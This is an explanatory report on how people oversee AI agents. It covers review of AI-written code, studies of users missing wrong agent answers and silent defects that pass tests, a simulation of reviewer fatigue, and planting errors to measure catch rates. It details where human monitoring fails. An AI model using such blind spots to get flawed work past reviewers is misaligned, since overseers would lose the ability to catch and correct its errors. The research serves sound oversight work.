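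Reviewers don't appear to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that the share reviewed by people was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code.

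*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, warns that the volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes StrongDM, a company that has abandoned human review and whose instructions to its agents state that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### Reading an agent's trace

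Counting reviews doesn't measure whether people find the errors in the work they review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and displays each step with a screenshot. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

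The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent read the right price at the end.

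In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the eight were wrong. Participants were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one. When they identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one.

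However, the reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants stopped rejecting right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Each of these averages comes from only 11 cases, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

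The checklist may have raised participants' confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. When it was false, the tick looked like a second source of evidence but repeated the agent's mistake, much as the autopilot's position on the *Royal Majesty* repeated the error in the GPS position. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Few people would do that in everyday use, since it removes the reason for having an agent.

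### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined what people do when nothing seems wrong. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python programming completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

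The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their ratings would have been a poor way to find the bad reviews.

Most participants did not simply accept the code:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
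|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

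Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 49 per cent of the tasks, and recognised the defect in 86 per cent of those. They missed defects mainly because they looked in the wrong place. They made at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so counting any extra check as diligent monitoring would have classed them as diligent in all 65.

Monitoring is therefore harder to measure here than in the dial experiments, where a look at a dial was usually enough to read it. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the people who found a defect from those who missed it, but time did. Those who found one took 10.8 minutes on average and those who missed it took 5.8, though part of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17 per cent.

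A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. It also differs from the AutoCAMS experiments, in which students who saw one early wrong diagnosis stayed more careful for the whole session.

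### When the reviewer gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that having people approve every action an AI agent takes can let more dangerous actions through. The evidence is a simulation with an imaginary reviewer, not data from people.

In the simulation, an automatic guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan had judged 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. With each review after that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

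| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The catch rate of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 drops to the 20 per cent floor at the 65th review. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly, this reviewer catches about 48 per cent of them when the guard sends all 125 actions. If the guard sends only 80, the reviewer catches about 65 per cent of the dangerous ones among them, but never sees the other 45 actions. Sending 80 is better only if they include more than three-quarters of the dangerous actions.

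So the reviewer's tiredness alone is not a reason to send fewer actions for review. If the guard selected 80 at random, the reviewer would catch only 41 per cent of all the dangerous actions, fewer than by reviewing everything. Sending fewer actions helps only if the guard can distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

In this model, showing the reviewer the riskiest actions first would also help, because the routine approvals would do no harm once the risky actions had been reviewed. That could work for a backlog of pull requests, but not for an agent that must wait for permission before its next step. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, although breaks restored detection in Mackworth's clock test. The simulation shows that more review can be worse, but researchers would have to measure real reviewers to find out how much review is too much.

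### How good the reviewer has to be

The amount of review an agent needs also depends on how accurate its work is after review:

share of work that is right = share accepted unreviewed × its accuracy + share reviewed × its accuracy after review

Suppose a hospital wants 85 per cent of an agent's reports to be right, and 80 per cent of the reports it accepts unreviewed are right. If review always produces the right answer, the hospital has to review a quarter of the reports. If 90 per cent of reviewed reports are right, it has to review half of them, and if only 85 per cent are right, it has to review every report.

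Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, made a similar calculation for 16 agent systems that audited patient records. In each of 750 cases, the agent had to answer a question, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan, and state its confidence. The researchers calculated how many of the least confident answers a person would have to review to reach various targets. They assumed the accuracy after review rather than measuring it.

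The average share of cases needing review was 39 per cent at an assumed accuracy of 100 per cent, 53 per cent at 90 per cent and 76 per cent at 80 per cent. To reach the same target, Claude Sonnet 5 needed review in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 39 per cent, although the two were almost equally accurate on their own. They differed because Sonnet's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right.

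For their main results, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be 90 per cent accurate, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Their figures imply that about 39 per cent of Sonnet's answers were wrong in the half of cases where it was least confident. Even a reviewer who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to correct three-quarters of the errors to reach 90 per cent. If that reviewer corrected errors only as often as the programmers fixed silent defects, accuracy would be about 77 per cent. Doctors may be much better at checking audits than the programmers were at checking code, but a hospital should measure this before relying on the calculation.

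The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate no matter how many cases they see. If they tire, a hospital that sends them more cases to make up for their mistakes may cause more mistakes.

### Why an approval rate doesn't measure overtrust

A manager who wants to know whether reviewers trust an agent too much may look at how often they approve its actions, because software records this automatically. But suppose that an agent takes 2,000 actions and 95 per cent of them are right, so 100 are wrong. Three reviewers each approve 95 per cent:

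| Reviewer | Right actions rejected | Wrong actions rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 0 | 100 | 95% |
| Rejects one action in 20 at random | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Rejects only right actions | 100 | 0 | 95% |

A manager can't tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer catches every error or none. But a manager who also knows the failure rate can work out the most errors the reviewer could have caught. If 100 of 2,000 actions are errors and the reviewer approves 99 per cent of the actions, the reviewer rejects only 20 and so catches at most 20 errors. This doesn't prove overtrust, because the reviewer may know the failure rate and have decided that most of the errors do too little harm to be worth finding.

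Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. If an agent's accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent, a perfect reviewer's approval rate also rises from 90 to 98 per cent, which would look like growing complacency.

People may also disagree about which actions are wrong. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Real reviewers who trust an agent equally may also reject different numbers of its actions because they accept different levels of risk.

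### Planting errors

A manager can estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in the work. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 per cent. This result rules out a very low catch rate, but 20 planted errors are too few to tell a mediocre reviewer from a good one. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate takes nearly 100.

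Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a 100-item sample with only two defects, where missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The example is about AI systems that grade code, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

A sample with many planted errors makes a reviewer's rejections look more reliable than they are in ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct items. If half of the items contain errors, 92 per cent of the rejections are right. If 2 per cent do, only 20 per cent are right. The manager therefore has to record false alarms as well as caught errors, and recalculate the share of rejections that are right using the normal error rate.

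When a manager plants errors to test reviewers, the choice of errors can matter more than the number. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8 per cent in another. A manager could therefore judge the same reviewers good or hopeless, depending on which kind of error the manager planted. A fair test needs errors like those the agent makes, including ones that people find hard to see, but the manager is least likely to know about the hard-to-see errors.

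Reviewers may also change their behaviour when they learn about the test. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their results. One participant suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Checking more carefully is useful if the test is meant to keep reviewers alert, but it makes the score overstate how many errors they would catch without the test.

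Planted errors are harder to anticipate when they are rare, but reviewers then take longer to encounter them. At one planted error per 100 items, a reviewer who handles 40 items a day needs 50 working days to encounter 20. The software also has to withdraw each planted error after the reviewer's decision so that the error never takes effect.

If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors (60 per cent), the manager can't tell whether the reviewer overtrusts the agent without also finding out how many errors the reviewer expects. A log of the files the reviewer opened would help the manager tell whether the reviewer missed the other eight errors because they didn't look or because they didn't recognise the errors.
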